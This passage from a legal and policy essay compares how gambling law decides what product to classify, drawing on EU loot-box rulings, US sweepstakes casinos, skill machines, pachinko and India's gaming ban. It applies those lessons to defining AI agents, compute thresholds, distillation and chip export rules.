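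Critics object that this approach avoids the question of harm. They say regulators began with a list of possible remedies while research on how loot boxes affect players was still at an early stage. EU consumer law is mostly meant to correct an imbalance of information, assuming that informed customers can look after themselves, whereas gambling law controls who may sell a product and how much people may play. Some proposals labelled "consumer protection" borrow spending limits and cooling-off periods from gambling law without first establishing that the harm justifies them.

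The right remedy depends on the harm. Suppose each €2 box in a game has a 1 percent chance of containing a rare item. A player needs 69 boxes, costing €138, for an even chance of getting it. Publishing the odds should help if the problem is that players don't realise this, but it probably won't help players who know the odds and can't stop. A regulator that chooses consumer law because it is available may be assuming, without evidence, that the problem is players not understanding the odds.

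The same danger exists with agents. Hacking law treats Amazon's complaint as one about intrusion, while data protection law would focus on customers' information. Neither addresses whether a website should be able to exclude an agent that its customers want to use, a question that Warner's bill answers directly.

Not all critics of the loot box proposals want a special law immediately. One suggestion is to use the EU's existing ban on unfair commercial practices against the worst designs and keep gambling law available for later. Researchers could then study the harm before legislators define a category around it.

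### Acting before the harm

The main objection to relying on general law is that much of it helps people only after they have lost something. That is often good enough, as when a shopper who receives the wrong shoes can return them, but it is much less useful when an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records or when the developer cannot pay for the damage.

European law has gaps of this kind despite its many statutes. The AI Act's requirements on risk management and logging apply to high-risk systems, so they do not cover an ordinary shopping assistant. Nannini and colleagues think the EU's general product safety regulation probably excludes software that is not part of a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software, but it protects against attacks, not harm the software causes in normal use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no law currently requires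 developers to prevent that harm. The operators of outside services that an agent finds and uses while running also fall almost entirely outside the AI Act's categories.

Compensation is uneven too. A revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, makes producers liable for damage caused by defective software even if they were not negligent. But the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and many other claims still depend on 27 national systems.

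Supporters can reply that liability also works in advance, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Breaking the AI Act's requirements would also be strong evidence that a product was defective. The ban on manipulation and the data protection rules also apply before any harm occurs, and neither requires classifying a product as an agent. Legislators could close the product safety gap by extending the general regulation to all software, as they did with the liability directive.

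This is a good answer for large companies that sell to the public, but a weaker one for small companies, which risk little if they have few assets. Insurance could protect their victims, but Nannini and colleagues cite research indicating that traditional insurers are excluding AI from their policies.

A general duty to sell safe software would also be too vague to replace the duties on records and revocation in Warner's draft. Legislators who want those duties must specify who owes them, but they could do so by naming an action, such as spending a user's money, without defining an agent.

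## Whether to classify the part or the whole product

Suppose a law imposes duties on any software that spends a user's money. An AI shopping assistant contains a model that chooses the purchase, a program that charges the card and software connecting the two. The law could apply to one of these parts or to the whole assistant. Lawyers have to decide which to classify before they can apply any test, and people who agree on the test can still reach opposite answers by applying it to different things.

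The Pennsylvania Skill machine raised the same question, because its reels alone were a game of chance and only the memory game made skill matter. Loot boxes have produced a sharper disagreement among authorities in the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria, which have all considered the packs in one football video game.

Electronic Arts (EA) publishes the game, which it called FIFA until recently. In the Ultimate Team mode, people assemble a squad of virtual footballers and play matches against other squads. They can get new footballers from packs, which Austria's supreme court, the OGH (2026), described in detail. People buy packs with coins earned by playing or with points bought for real money. A bronze pack, for example, holds twelve bronze items, including three to six footballers and one rare item, but an algorithm picks which ones. Every pack contains something, but its contents don't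 carry over to the next year's edition.

### The Dutch reversal

In 2018 the Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, studied loot boxes in ten games. It found that four broke the law, because chance determined what the loot boxes contained and players could trade the prizes outside the game, which gave the prizes a market value (CMS's *Dutch court allows regulator to fine Electronic Arts for FIFA loot boxes*). FIFA 18 was one of the four. The regulator treated the loot box itself as the game and left the football out of its analysis.

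EA disagreed and released FIFA 19 that September. The following March, the regulator told EA that the new edition also broke the law (Kansspelautoriteit's penalty decision, *Besluit last onder dwangsom*). It then ordered EA to remove the packs or pay €250,000 a week, up to €5 million for each of two EA companies. The regulator wanted to protect vulnerable groups such as minors and keep gaming strictly separate from gambling (GamesIndustry.biz's *EA fined €10m over loot boxes*).

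The District Court of The Hague upheld the order in October 2020. People could open packs without playing a match, so the court considered the packs a stand-alone game (AKD's *Loot boxes are legal in the Netherlands* (2022)).

On 9 March 2022 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, reversed that ruling. It held that the regulator should have asked whether the video game as a whole, rather than the packs alone, was a game of chance, and decided that most players experience FIFA as a game of skill. In SCL's *Loot boxes are NOT gambling under Dutch law* (2022), the researcher Leon Xiao called this "a paradigm shift" because regulators and academics had previously assessed the loot box alone.

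The Dutch supreme court had already held in 1991 that gambling law does not cover a game of chance that is an inseparable part of a game of skill. In *Dutch Gambling Authority vs Electronic Arts, and the future of loot boxes*, Otto was surprised by the evidence the Council of State used to decide what was inseparable. The Council looked at how most people play, and gave particular weight to a figure showing that players earned 92 percent of packs and bought 8 percent. It added that the answer might differ if people opened loot boxes on a large scale only to trade the contents.

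The 92 percent figure is a share of packs, not of players or money spent. Suppose 100 players open 10,000 packs and earn all but 800, which five of them buy. Those five have bought an average of 160 packs each, but the group has still earned 92 percent of its packs. Gambling law exists largely to protect people like those five. In a 2018 survey of 7,422 gamers by Zendle and Cairns, problem gamblers spent an average of $38.24 a month on loot boxes and others spent $11.14 (Esports Legal News' *Austrian Supreme Court Declares FIFA Loot Boxes Not Gambling* (2026)). This suggests that the majority's experience is a poor guide to the minority's, though it does not prove that loot boxes cause harm.

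The ruling also has less effect on loot boxes that stand alone, because if a website sells nothing but boxes, a court has no larger game to classify. The regulator fined another company, Virtual Coin Gaming, €600,000 over loot boxes offered through websites (CMS's *Dutch gambling regulator fines Virtual Coin Gaming EUR 600,000*). Not all Dutch politicians accepted the distinction. In June 2022, members of six parties called for stricter rules and possibly a ban (Clifford Chance's *The ultimate loot drop* (2022)).

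### Belgium and the Antwerp judgment

Belgium's gambling regulator also examined FIFA 18 in 2018 and concluded that its paid loot boxes were games of chance. Belgian law defines a game of chance as a game with a wager, a chance of winning or losing, and some randomness, which can be a secondary factor.

A court in Antwerp applied those elements on 16 January 2025 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A man with a gambling problem had spent €67,813.03 in ten months on loot boxes in *Top War: Battle Game*, made by the Chinese company River Game. He sued Apple, which offered the game in its App Store. The court classified the loot boxes, not the whole game, and found all four elements. It then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Apple's general awareness of the Belgian position was enough to make it responsible for this particular game. Apple settled in June, so the question went unanswered.

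The Antwerp judges noted that the random rewards could help players advance in the game, and treated this as a reason to call the boxes gambling. In the Dutch case, a similar connection between the packs and the game was the reason for not judging the packs separately.

Belgium might well have reached the same result by classifying the whole game, because its law resembles an any-chance test. If a random pack affects the matches, they are partly random too. But under a predominance test, skill elsewhere in the product can outweigh the chance in one part.

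| What the court classifies | Predominance test | Any-chance test |
|---|---|---|
| The pack alone | Game of chance | Game of chance |
| The football game with its packs | Game of skill | Game of chance |

### The Austrian rulings

Austrian courts at first ordered refunds. In February 2023 a district court ordered Sony, which sells the points in its PlayStation Store, to repay a player €338.26. That August a Vienna court awarded another player €10,800. But in September 2024 Vienna's higher regional court rejected a claim because the player had wanted the contents only for use in the game (DLA Piper, 2024).

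The OGH upheld that decision on 18 December 2025 (DLA Piper's *Supreme Court Shifts the Playing Field* (2026)). Padronus, a company that funds such claims, called the judgment flawed and hoped that other judges of the court would disagree (Wccftech's *Austrian Supreme Court Declares EA Sport FC’s Loot Boxes*), but other panels followed it in January and February. On 10 March 2026, the OGH dismissed a claim for €10,057.69 without a full review because it had already answered the question in earlier rulings.

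In the January judgment, the essential preliminary issue was whether to examine the packs in isolation or Ultimate Team in its entirety. The judges chose the whole, mainly because people typically buy packs to build a strong squad sooner and cannot transfer the contents out of the game. They accepted that packs tempt people to keep buying and that some players watch strangers open packs online, but did not think either fact made opening packs a separate game.

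They then applied Austria's version of the predominance test and found that a skilful player could beat someone with a better squad. Austrian courts class a two-phase game as one of chance overall if a player must be lucky in the first phase to have any use for skill in the second. They distinguished FIFA from such games because nobody needed a particular pack to win.

The judges' two arguments are in tension. They justified looking at the whole product by stressing that packs serve the matches, but they classed the whole as a game of skill by stressing that success in the matches does not depend on packs. Both can be true if packs help without being decisive. But the less the packs matter to the football, the harder it is to see why the football should determine the packs' legal status.

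The evidence on skill was also one-sided, because the player, who had the burden of proving that chance predominated, hardly contested the companies' account. At a 2019 tournament, squads cost an average of 32 million coins, equivalent to about $27,000 in points, according to Esports Legal News, and one professional called the format "extremely 'pay to win'". A better-prepared claimant could have made better use of this evidence, though it does not show that money decides matches between ordinary players.

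Fachstelle Glücksspielsucht's *Stellungnahme zum OGH-Urteil 6 Ob 228/24h (Lootboxen in „FIFA Ultimate Team“)*, a statement by Austrian addiction services, argues that many people are playing two games. Some open packs to console themselves after losing a match. The statement suggests that, by the court's logic, a roulette table would be inseparable from a hotel if the prize were a free night. The comparison shows the weakness of relying on where people can use a prize, because a seller decides that. It is unfair in one respect, though, since hotel guests do not normally play roulette to improve their stay.

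Petschinka and Terharen (2026), in *Lootboxen*, an article in an Austrian law journal, leave open whether other areas of law must look at the whole game, as gambling law does. They think Austria's youth protection laws could apply to the loot box mechanism itself, even if the item inside is purely decorative. The EU's ban on manipulative design, by contrast, usually depends on the combined effect of several features.

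### When an item becomes a prize

A dispute about prizes raises a similar question about where the product ends. FIFA's terms forbid players to sell coins or accounts for money, but players sell them anyway on an unofficial market they have built around the game. A rare footballer has no monetary value if the product is only the game, but may have a price if the product includes that market.

If a €2 box has a 1 percent chance of containing an item that sells for €100 on an unofficial website, its prizes are worth €1 on average, regardless of the terms of use.

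The French regulator concluded in 2018 that a loot box would be gambling if players could resell its contents for real money, on the game's own site or a dedicated one. Under Belgian law, a prize counts if it has value to the player, even if it cannot be resold. Federal courts in California dismissed *Coffee v. Google* and *Taylor v. Apple* partly because virtual items were not a "thing of value", although the *Coffee* court suggested that prizes tradable outside the game might change the answer. The trade body Video Games Europe, in its *Statement on the Dutch Council of State's decision* (2022), would count only prizes that the game company itself lets players cash out.

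In one of the early Austrian refund rulings, the court relied on resale, which it thought gave the items financial value (Lewis Silkin's *Out of the box thinking*). In December 2025 the OGH called unofficial markets irrelevant because they lie outside the game that the contract defines. In February and March 2026 the OGH no longer needed to decide whether the items had value, or whether the clauses against transferring them were valid, because it had already classed the whole game as one of skill.

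A company can rule out a prize in its contract while players go on trading, so regulators who look only at the contract could miss a real market. But if they count every unofficial sale, they hold the company responsible for a market that it may have tried to close. For products that the FIFA rulings do not cover, Aichmayr, in the same issue of the journal, proposes asking whether the contents have a market value that depends on their rarity and whether the publisher tolerates or deliberately encourages resale. By that standard, packs of physical trading cards usually involve a financial gamble.

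### Models, systems and groups of agents

The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk threshold to the model and its high-risk category to the whole system. The developer of a very large model therefore has duties even if every product built on it is harmless, and a recruitment system can be high-risk even if it runs on a small model.

Classifying both the model and the whole system is useful because each exposes different dangers. A flaw in a model can reappear in thousands of systems, so testing the model once takes less work than finding the flaw in each system. But nobody can tell from the model alone whether a system will let it make payments. When both are classified, neither the model's developer nor the company building on it sees everything, so the Act requires the developer to give that company documentation.

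California's frontier AI law measures training compute model by model. A product could combine three models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. Their combined training would total 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well over the law's threshold, but none of them would count as a frontier model.

Groups of agents present the same problem. Suppose a company must approve any purchase above €1,000 that an agent makes, and ten of its agents each spend €900 on parts of one project. Together they have spent €9,000 without anyone's approval. Treating the group as the unit would solve this if someone can tell which agents belong to it, which is fairly easy when one company runs them all but much harder when agents from several companies exchange a few messages and then separate.

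### A purchasing assistant

A small law firm might use an AI assistant to keep its office supplied with printer paper. The office manager would enter a budget of €200 a month and leave the assistant to run.

| Part | What it does | Plans? | Spends money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program | Lists products and prices | No | No |
| Language model | Decides what to buy and writes requests | Yes | No |
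| Control program | Passes requests to the other programs and returns the results | No | Not directly |
| Payment program | Charges the card | No | Yes |
| Whole assistant | Keeps the office supplied | Yes | Yes |

Each supplier can truthfully say that it sells only a tool, in the everyday sense of something other software uses. Under the July 2026 text of California's SB 1106, an agent had to both pursue goals in several steps and act in the world, so only the whole assistant would clearly qualify. But under the federal E-SIGN Act, the payment program might count as an "electronic agent" by itself, because it charges the card without anyone reviewing the transaction.

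The whole assistant can also be a tool in the legal sense. The Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity's shopping assistant was a tool under a hacking law. The same assistant can be both an agent and a tool. One statute could require its provider to keep records because the assistant is an agent, while another could treat its purchases as the law firm's own because the assistant is the firm's tool.

Now suppose the firm needs four boxes of paper at €25 each. The model misreads a page listing paper in cartons of five boxes and orders four cartons. The payment program charges €500. The model made a mistake, but the payment program worked as its supplier promised. The budget existed only in the text the manager typed for the model, and nobody had set a limit in the payment program. An inspector who tested the parts one at a time could easily miss this fault, because it lies in how somebody put them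 together.

Classifying the whole product can also overlook a danger. If a software company adds the same assistant to a word processor as a button, nearly everything the product does will still be text editing. A test based on whether the product *mainly* acts on its own would exclude it, because the text editing would outweigh the assistant, as the football outweighed the packs in Austria. The test would therefore cover the stand-alone assistant but not the one in the word processor, although both can overspend by the same amount.

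### Settling the unit in a statute

Legislators could apply a definition to "any product or feature" that performs a listed action, such as spending a user's money. That would cover the button in the word processor and, in gambling law, the pack inside the football game. But it would also cover ordinary payment programs, whose suppliers don't control what a customer's assistant buys. And it could still miss abilities that appear only when several parts work together.

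Classifying the whole product, as the user receives it, would catch those combinations. The main drawback is that the harmless parts of a large product can then outweigh a risky feature. Legislators can avoid this by covering any product that can do the listed thing without approval, even if it mostly does other things. The law would then cover an entire office suite because of one button, so legislators would also have to limit the provider's duties to what that button does. If the button makes purchases, for example, the provider would keep records of purchases but not of every spelling correction. This combination seems best for agents because regulators would still look at the whole product without having to weigh its writing features against its shopping features.

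A statute could instead treat a part as separate if people can buy or use it on its own, or if enough of them do. This is close to the Dutch approach, and it means companies don't need to have every feature classified. Its weakness is that most of the evidence is in the company's own records and can change after release. Otto notes that nobody knows how the Dutch court would treat a game in which players earned only 60 percent of the packs. A fixed percentage would settle that question but still not account for the heavy spenders.

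Legislators also need to say who owes the duties. The natural choice is the company that assembles an assistant, since it decides which permissions to grant and sets the spending limit. But it may be a small firm that cannot examine the model inside. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires suppliers of components to agree in writing on the information and help they will give. Both sides must spend time and pay lawyers to draw up these agreements, which do not help when users assemble an assistant themselves from free parts.

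A law could count together the actions of all agents working for the same user or company. The ten agents in the earlier example would then need approval once their combined spending passed €1,000. The company would have to link their records, which is a modest burden for purchases but could become intrusive if the law required it for all their actions.

Finally, a statute should say whether a product's classification depends on uses that the seller forbids. Aichmayr's question about toleration could apply outside gambling. If a developer bans customers from using its general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, but knows that many do so anyway and lets them continue, the law could treat screening as one of the product's uses. A regulator would have to prove what the developer knew, and some developers might monitor their customers less to avoid that knowledge.

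## Whether companies can redesign products to fall outside a definition

When New York's constitutional convention debated its gambling clause in 1894, one delegate predicted that gamblers would get around a list of banned games within twenty-four hours. Critics of precise definitions still make his argument. Once a legislature or court publishes its test, companies know which feature to change and can leave the rest alone. Defenders reply that a redesign costs money, may put customers off and can still fail in court, so most companies will find it easier to comply.

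Gambling companies have tried to remove each of the three elements of the legal definition of gambling: payment, chance and prize. The cases differ most in how much customers would notice. Some customers can no longer win money, which makes it a different product, while others are still making the same bet under a new name.

### Removing the payment

A soft-drink company can hide prize codes under its bottle caps as long as it also sends codes to people who write in and ask. Nobody has to pay for a chance to win, so the promotion is not a lottery. Sweepstakes casinos rely on the same rule to offer online slot machines without a licence.

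Hoppe (2026), in *Is the Sweepstakes Gaming Model Still Commercially and Legally Viable*, describes the usual sweepstakes design, which has two currencies. Players buy "gold coins", which they can use in the games but cannot redeem for prizes. They also receive "sweeps coins", either as a free bonus with a purchase or by mailing a request, and can redeem those for prizes. Suppose $20 buys 20,000 gold coins and comes with 20 free sweeps coins, each worth $1 once the player has won with it. The receipt shows only a purchase of gold coins for entertainment, though many customers presumably wanted the sweeps coins.

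California's supreme court had already rejected a similar arrangement. California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 831* (2025) describes a 2015 case about internet cafés that sold computer or phone time with free sweepstakes entries. The owners said that customers got what they paid for and that a central server had set the results in advance. The court decided that the entries drew in many customers, and that the terminals, software and server together made up a slot machine. The committee therefore asked whether the state needed a new crime. The state attorney general could already sue for up to $2,500 per violation, and had won a multimillion-dollar judgment against a supplier of sweepstakes games.

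The legislature created the crime anyway. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 831* (2025), an "online sweepstakes game" is illegal if it is available online, uses a "dual-currency system of payment", simulates gambling, and awards cash or an equivalent. Operators, and payment processors or advertisers that knowingly and wilfully support them, risk a year in jail and a $25,000 fine.

A company could avoid meeting the second condition by dropping a currency. The poker site ClubWPT Gold did so in September 2025, before the governor had signed the bill. It began selling poker training tools that came with redeemable chips, and Yardbarker reported that the change appeared designed to get around the legal obstacles to the old model. *Breaking Down 9 Dual-Currency Alternatives Offered By Sweeps Casinos*, Bain's survey for a trade site, describes several other alternatives.

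| Site | What the customer now pays for | Can the customer still win money? |
|---|---|---|
| ClubWPT Gold | Poker training tools, with redeemable chips | Yes |
| Card Crush | Boxes of fantasy cards and "mystery coins" | Yes |
| AceBet | Packs of physical cards, with sweeps coins | Yes |
| Thrillaroo | A subscription, plus redeemable tokens | Yes |
| VGW's sites in California | Gold coins only | No |

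VGW, one of the largest operators, has complied in the ordinary sense, because its Californian customers can play but cannot cash out. Thrillaroo is harder to judge. It refunds any net loss at the end of each subscription period, so it has given up a casino's usual source of income. But its customers still pay a subscription for the chance to win, so the subscription may only have replaced the wager as the payment. The first three sites have changed little except what the customer buys along with the coins.

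These sites may be illegal even in California. The new crime requires two currencies, but the same law also amended a civil rule on sweepstakes, in which dual currency is only one of three alternative criteria. Another covers simulated gambling that "otherwise connects" a player with cash prizes, which seems to describe Card Crush. The company's lawyers would point to the law's first section, where the legislature states that it was targeting dual-currency games. A gaming lawyer quoted in Sweepsy's *Gaming Attorney Discusses Durability Of 4 Sweeps Casino Pivots* called the single-currency model "legally dangerous", since a coin that people buy, stake and redeem looks like an ordinary wager. Companies had used the second currency to argue that nobody was paying to gamble, so dropping it to avoid the new law weakens their defence under older gambling law.

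### Adding some skill

In *In re: Three Pennsylvania Skill Amusement Devices*, Wecht wrote that the predominance test "provides the explanation for the existence" of skill games. His opinion also describes the 1983 ruling that established the test in Pennsylvania. In that case, the court called an electronic poker machine a gambling device because skill, such as knowing the odds, could "improve the outcome" but could not "determine it".

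A designer who read that ruling would know to build a feature that let skill determine the outcome, even if few people used it. The Pennsylvania Skill machine's memory game was such a feature, because a player who completed it could not lose. The state argued that players were never meant to find it. The prompt appeared for a few seconds after a losing spin, only after the option to spin again had returned, and the game paused for about fourteen seconds between some rounds. The machine's other interactive feature, which let players turn one symbol "wild" to complete a row, was much easier to find and made them feel in control. The trial court found that this feature depended mostly on chance, and the manufacturer never relied on it in court.

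The redesign cost little because the memory game paid out so little. The manufacturer promised to indemnify shops and operators against claims that the machines were illegal, either because it was confident that they were legal or because they were profitable enough to justify the risk. After the legislature named skill machines in the gaming law in 2017, the industry argued that the law did not apply to unlicensed ones. That argument succeeded until the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found the machines unlawful in June 2026. The court split 4–2, although the two partial dissenters agreed that the criminal code covered the machines, according to The Express' *Skill games are unlawful, PA Supreme Court finds* (2026).

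Other states acted on skill machines sooner. Wyoming began licensing them in 2020, and Kentucky banned them in 2023. Virginia's ban took effect in 2021, but a judge suspended it that December, and the state's supreme court restored it in October 2023.

A redesign can therefore succeed commercially and still lose in court. Caruso, Meyer and White (2026), in *Skill games are slot machines, must adhere to Pa.’s gambling law*, cite an estimate that taxing Pennsylvania's machines could eventually raise more than $1 billion a year, which gives some idea of how much money was at stake during the twelve years of delay. Defenders of published tests can fairly answer that the courts caused the delay, because the statutory definition eventually applied to the machines had covered devices that pay out "by reason of skill" since 2004.

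### Moving the prize next door

Pachinko is a Japanese game in which players fire small steel balls up a board studded with pins. Balls that fall into the right pockets win more balls. Players rent the balls, commonly at 4 yen each. Japan's penal code prohibits most gambling, and the law on amusement businesses forbids parlours from paying out cash or buying back their own prizes. Parlours may give goods as prizes, such as snacks or cigarettes.

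Most winners want money, and they get it in four steps:

1. The parlour exchanges the balls for a "special prize", such as a sliver of gold sealed in plastic.
2. The player takes it to a small booth nearby, which a separate business runs.
3. The booth buys it for cash.
4. The booth sells it to a wholesaler, which sells it back to the parlour.

No single business both runs the game and pays out money. The player notices a short walk.

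The system spread from Osaka in the early 1960s, partly to push out the gangs that had been buying prizes from players. This helps explain why the police, who license parlours and inspect machines, have left the exchange booths alone as long as they are independent of the parlour. In 2016 the cabinet told a member of parliament that the government knew some players sold their prizes to third parties, and that a parlour operating within the amusement law did not commit the crime of gambling. Regulators have concentrated on how much people can lose, and in 2018 they cut the machines' maximum payouts by about a third.

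Pachinko does not fully support either side of the dispute. The redesign is obvious to everyone and has lasted for sixty years, as the critics predict. But the authorities could have ended it by asking where the gold slivers go, and they preferred a supervised industry. The legal fiction now suits them as well as it suits the parlours. Under it, Japan strictly regulates the machines used for an activity that it does not officially call gambling.

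### Loot boxes in Belgium

Belgium's regulator declared in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal games of chance. *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, lists three options for publishers, which were changing their games, leaving the country or continuing to sell loot boxes. Leon Xiao wanted to know how many had continued.

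In *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*, Xiao (2023) checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games on Apple's Belgian store in mid-2022 for random rewards that players could buy with real money. Reviewers had approved his hypotheses and method before he collected the data, which made it difficult to change the question to fit the results. He expected almost no games to sell loot boxes, and the share to be lower than in Western countries without a ban.

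He found loot boxes in 82 of the 100 games. According to 80 Level, about 80 percent of the games rated suitable for children of 12 and over had them. An earlier British survey, which Xiao et al. cite, had found loot boxes in 59 of the 100 top games in Britain, where there was no ban. These figures make it hard to believe that Belgium's ban made loot boxes much less common, though they don't show that it made them more common, because the British figure is several years older.

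The study covers only one kind of phone on one date, has no Belgian figure from before 2018, and does not measure how much Belgians spent. The 82 percent is also a poor estimate of how many companies broke the law, because companies that withdrew a game are missing from the chart. If 30 of the top 100 games left Belgium and were replaced by 30 others, most of them selling loot boxes, the share could stay at 82 percent even though 30 publishers had obeyed. MCV/UK's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* lists Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix among the companies that stopped selling loot boxes there. Xiao thought that games from less scrupulous companies had replaced some of those that left. Most of the 82 games had not been tested in court, so some publishers could have argued that their version was legal.

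The study mostly found plain non-compliance. Unlike ClubWPT Gold, which rebuilt its product to fall outside a definition, these publishers went on selling the same loot boxes in Belgium. A better definition would not have helped, because the existing one already covered paid random rewards. The regulator lacked money and staff, and many publishers were abroad. Petrovskaya and Xiao also note that Belgian players have found their own ways around the ban.

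Pennsylvania found enforcement much easier once its supreme court had ruled. Within weeks of starting enforcement, the police were finding skill machines at fewer than 1 percent of the premises they visited. Officers can see a slot machine in a shop and remove it, but Belgium's justice minister, who accepted Xiao's results, cannot seize an app.

### Naming the product

Some legislatures have tried to end the arguments about skill and payment by prohibiting a product outright. India's Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, which parliament passed in August 2025, prohibits "online money games", which people pay to play in the hope of winning money, "irrespective of whether such game is based on skill, chance, or both". Anyone who offers one faces up to three years in prison and a fine of 10 million rupees. The Act also prohibits advertising the games and bars banks from processing payments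 for them.

This was a sharp change, because India's Supreme Court had protected games of skill since the 1950s and held in 1968 that rummy was mainly a game of skill. Companies built large businesses on those rulings. Dream11, the country's biggest fantasy sports site, stopped its paid contests within days of the vote. Other companies sued, arguing that the constitution leaves betting and gambling to the states and protects games of skill as a legitimate trade. In September 2025 the Supreme Court transferred the challenges from three high courts to itself, so that one court would decide whether the Act is valid.

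The Indian definition doesn't require an element of chance, so a company can't avoid it by using a memory game. To stay outside the definition, the company has to stop taking stakes or stop paying winners, and either would change what it sells. The weak point is the exemption for e-sports, whose organisers may charge entry fees and award prize money if the result depends solely on factors such as dexterity and strategic thinking. A company that presents a card game as a sport could therefore still argue that the game depends on skill, although the Act also requires e-sports to be officially recognised and registered.

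American states have been more specific. *Sweepstakes Casino Laws in 2026* (Reid, Schaller and Nelson, 2026) describes new laws in Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maine, Oklahoma and Tennessee, most of which refer to dual-currency payment. Indiana's covers "dual-currency or multi-currency" systems, so it would still apply to a site that added a third currency, but perhaps not to one that removed the second. New Jersey's law is wider. As quoted in DLA Piper's *States prohibit dual-currency game models* (2026), it covers any sweepstakes that people may enter "by paying or proffering something of value", and mentions dual currency only as an example. That should cover Card Crush, but read literally, it could also cover a prize draw that people enter by buying a box of cereal.

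Naming a product in law does solve some problems. Payment companies and game suppliers can tell which sites to drop, and several of the laws punish companies that knowingly keep working with them. New York's law also covers companies that check a player's location and affiliates that promote the sites (Venable (2026)). Naming the product also puts one agency in charge. Wyoming's gaming commission told legislators that it and the state's consumer protection unit kept passing sweepstakes cases back and forth (Chaffin (2026), in *Wyoming Eyes Sweepstakes Casino Ban*). The draft law before the legislators would classify the sites as illegal gambling and make running one a felony, and a leadership council agreed in November to sponsor it (ReadWrite's *Wyoming council backs felony sweepstakes casino ban* (2026)).

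In Louisiana, naming this type of site in legislation mostly strengthened existing law. The governor vetoed a ban in 2025 because he considered the sites already illegal. In 2026 he signed two bills that raised the maximum fine to $100,000 and allowed prosecutors to treat the offence as racketeering.

Legislatures that ban products by name have to act again for each new product, and they are slow. Pennsylvania's bill against sweepstakes casinos died on 30 November without a hearing (ReadWrite's *Pennsylvania's sweepstakes casino ban dies without a hearing* (2026)). Some of the replacements that Bain lists, such as skill contests played for sweeps coins, fall outside most of the bans already passed. One former sweepstakes bookmaker now sells event contracts, which are federally regulated. Even so, Hoppe concludes that companies can no longer rely on sweepstakes rules alone as a national legal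 strategy, because regulators increasingly look at the whole product. The bans have made the business harder and pushed part of it elsewhere.

Which feature a law names matters more than whether it names one. Operators adopted "dual-currency" systems for legal reasons, so they lose little by dropping them. India's law names the transaction that customers come for, which operators can't drop as easily.

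### Distillation

The closest AI equivalent to dropping a currency may be distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. California's threshold counts the computing used to train the small model but not the computing used to train the large one.

Training a small model on a large model's output works well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large model R1. One, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. R1 itself solved 79.8 percent. Training on R1's examples gave the smaller model most of R1's ability at this task with very little extra computing.

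The same method could take a model out of a legal category. Suppose a laboratory trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold:

- The teacher has 400 billion active parameters and writes 1 trillion tokens of training text. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so this uses 8 × 10^23 operations.
- The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, including the teacher's. By the usual formula, this uses 3.6 × 10^24.

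The total is 4.4 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers should count the computing they use to generate training data, but that makes almost no difference here because using a model takes far less computing than training it. If the laboratory trains both models, it is still a frontier developer in California, but the student is not a frontier model and needs no transparency report. If another company trains the student, that company may have no obligations.

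No public evidence shows that anyone has distilled a model to avoid a regulatory threshold. DeepSeek's teacher model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, which was already below both thresholds, so DeepSeek did not need to distil it to avoid them. Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and some also do it to copy a competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, the companies broke Anthropic's terms to obtain its model's abilities, and probably not to avoid an American reporting duty.

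Legislators could close the gap by taking the teacher model into account when classifying a distilled model. New York's original RAISE Act did this if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing, a threshold that would have exempted students and hobbyists. But such a rule is difficult to enforce. A developer may not know how much of its training text came from which model, since the web now contains so much AI writing, and a company that had secretly copied a competitor's model would be unlikely to report it.

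### Staying just below the line

Developers could also stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it, but efficiency gains are enough to explain that.

Economists can distinguish avoidance from coincidence by checking for bunching just below a threshold. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen showed in 2016 that France has far more firms with 49 employees than one would expect from the number of firms of other sizes. If developers were avoiding a computing threshold, their models should bunch just below it, whereas efficiency gains would spread them over a wide range. Nobody outside the companies can run this test yet, because few developers publish exact figures and outside estimates are too rough.

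Deliberate avoidance is well documented for AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip that ran at 400, and said openly that it met the government's test. Nvidia later made the H800, a version of its next chip with data exchange slowed in the same way, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of them. A year after the first rule, the government dropped the data-speed threshold and restricted both the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed another chip to fit the new limits.

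This is good evidence that a company in the AI industry will design a product around a numerical threshold when a large market depends on it. The incentive under California's law is much weaker. A developer that stays below the threshold avoids publishing a report, but has to compete with a somewhat less capable model. The incentive would be stronger if the law required a licence or a long delay before release.

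### Agents sold as assistants

Companies could also try to keep a product outside a definition of "AI agent" by calling it an assistant. So far they have mostly done the opposite and called simpler products agents. The research firm Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents had real ones, and that the rest had renamed their chatbots and older automation software. The word "agent" helped sell products and carried few legal duties. If legislators add duties, some companies will presumably go back to calling their products assistants, although a name alone should make no difference under a functional test.

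A more serious redesign would change how the product works. Under the July text of California's SB 1106, software that waited for its user's consent might not have counted as an agent. A developer could add a pop-up that asks for consent before each step, with a large "approve all" button. This is a prediction, since the bill never became law and developers have had no reason to design around it. The closest documented step is Wilson Sonsini's advice to avoid direct connections to other companies' sites, which would change an agent's technical design while letting it do the same shopping.

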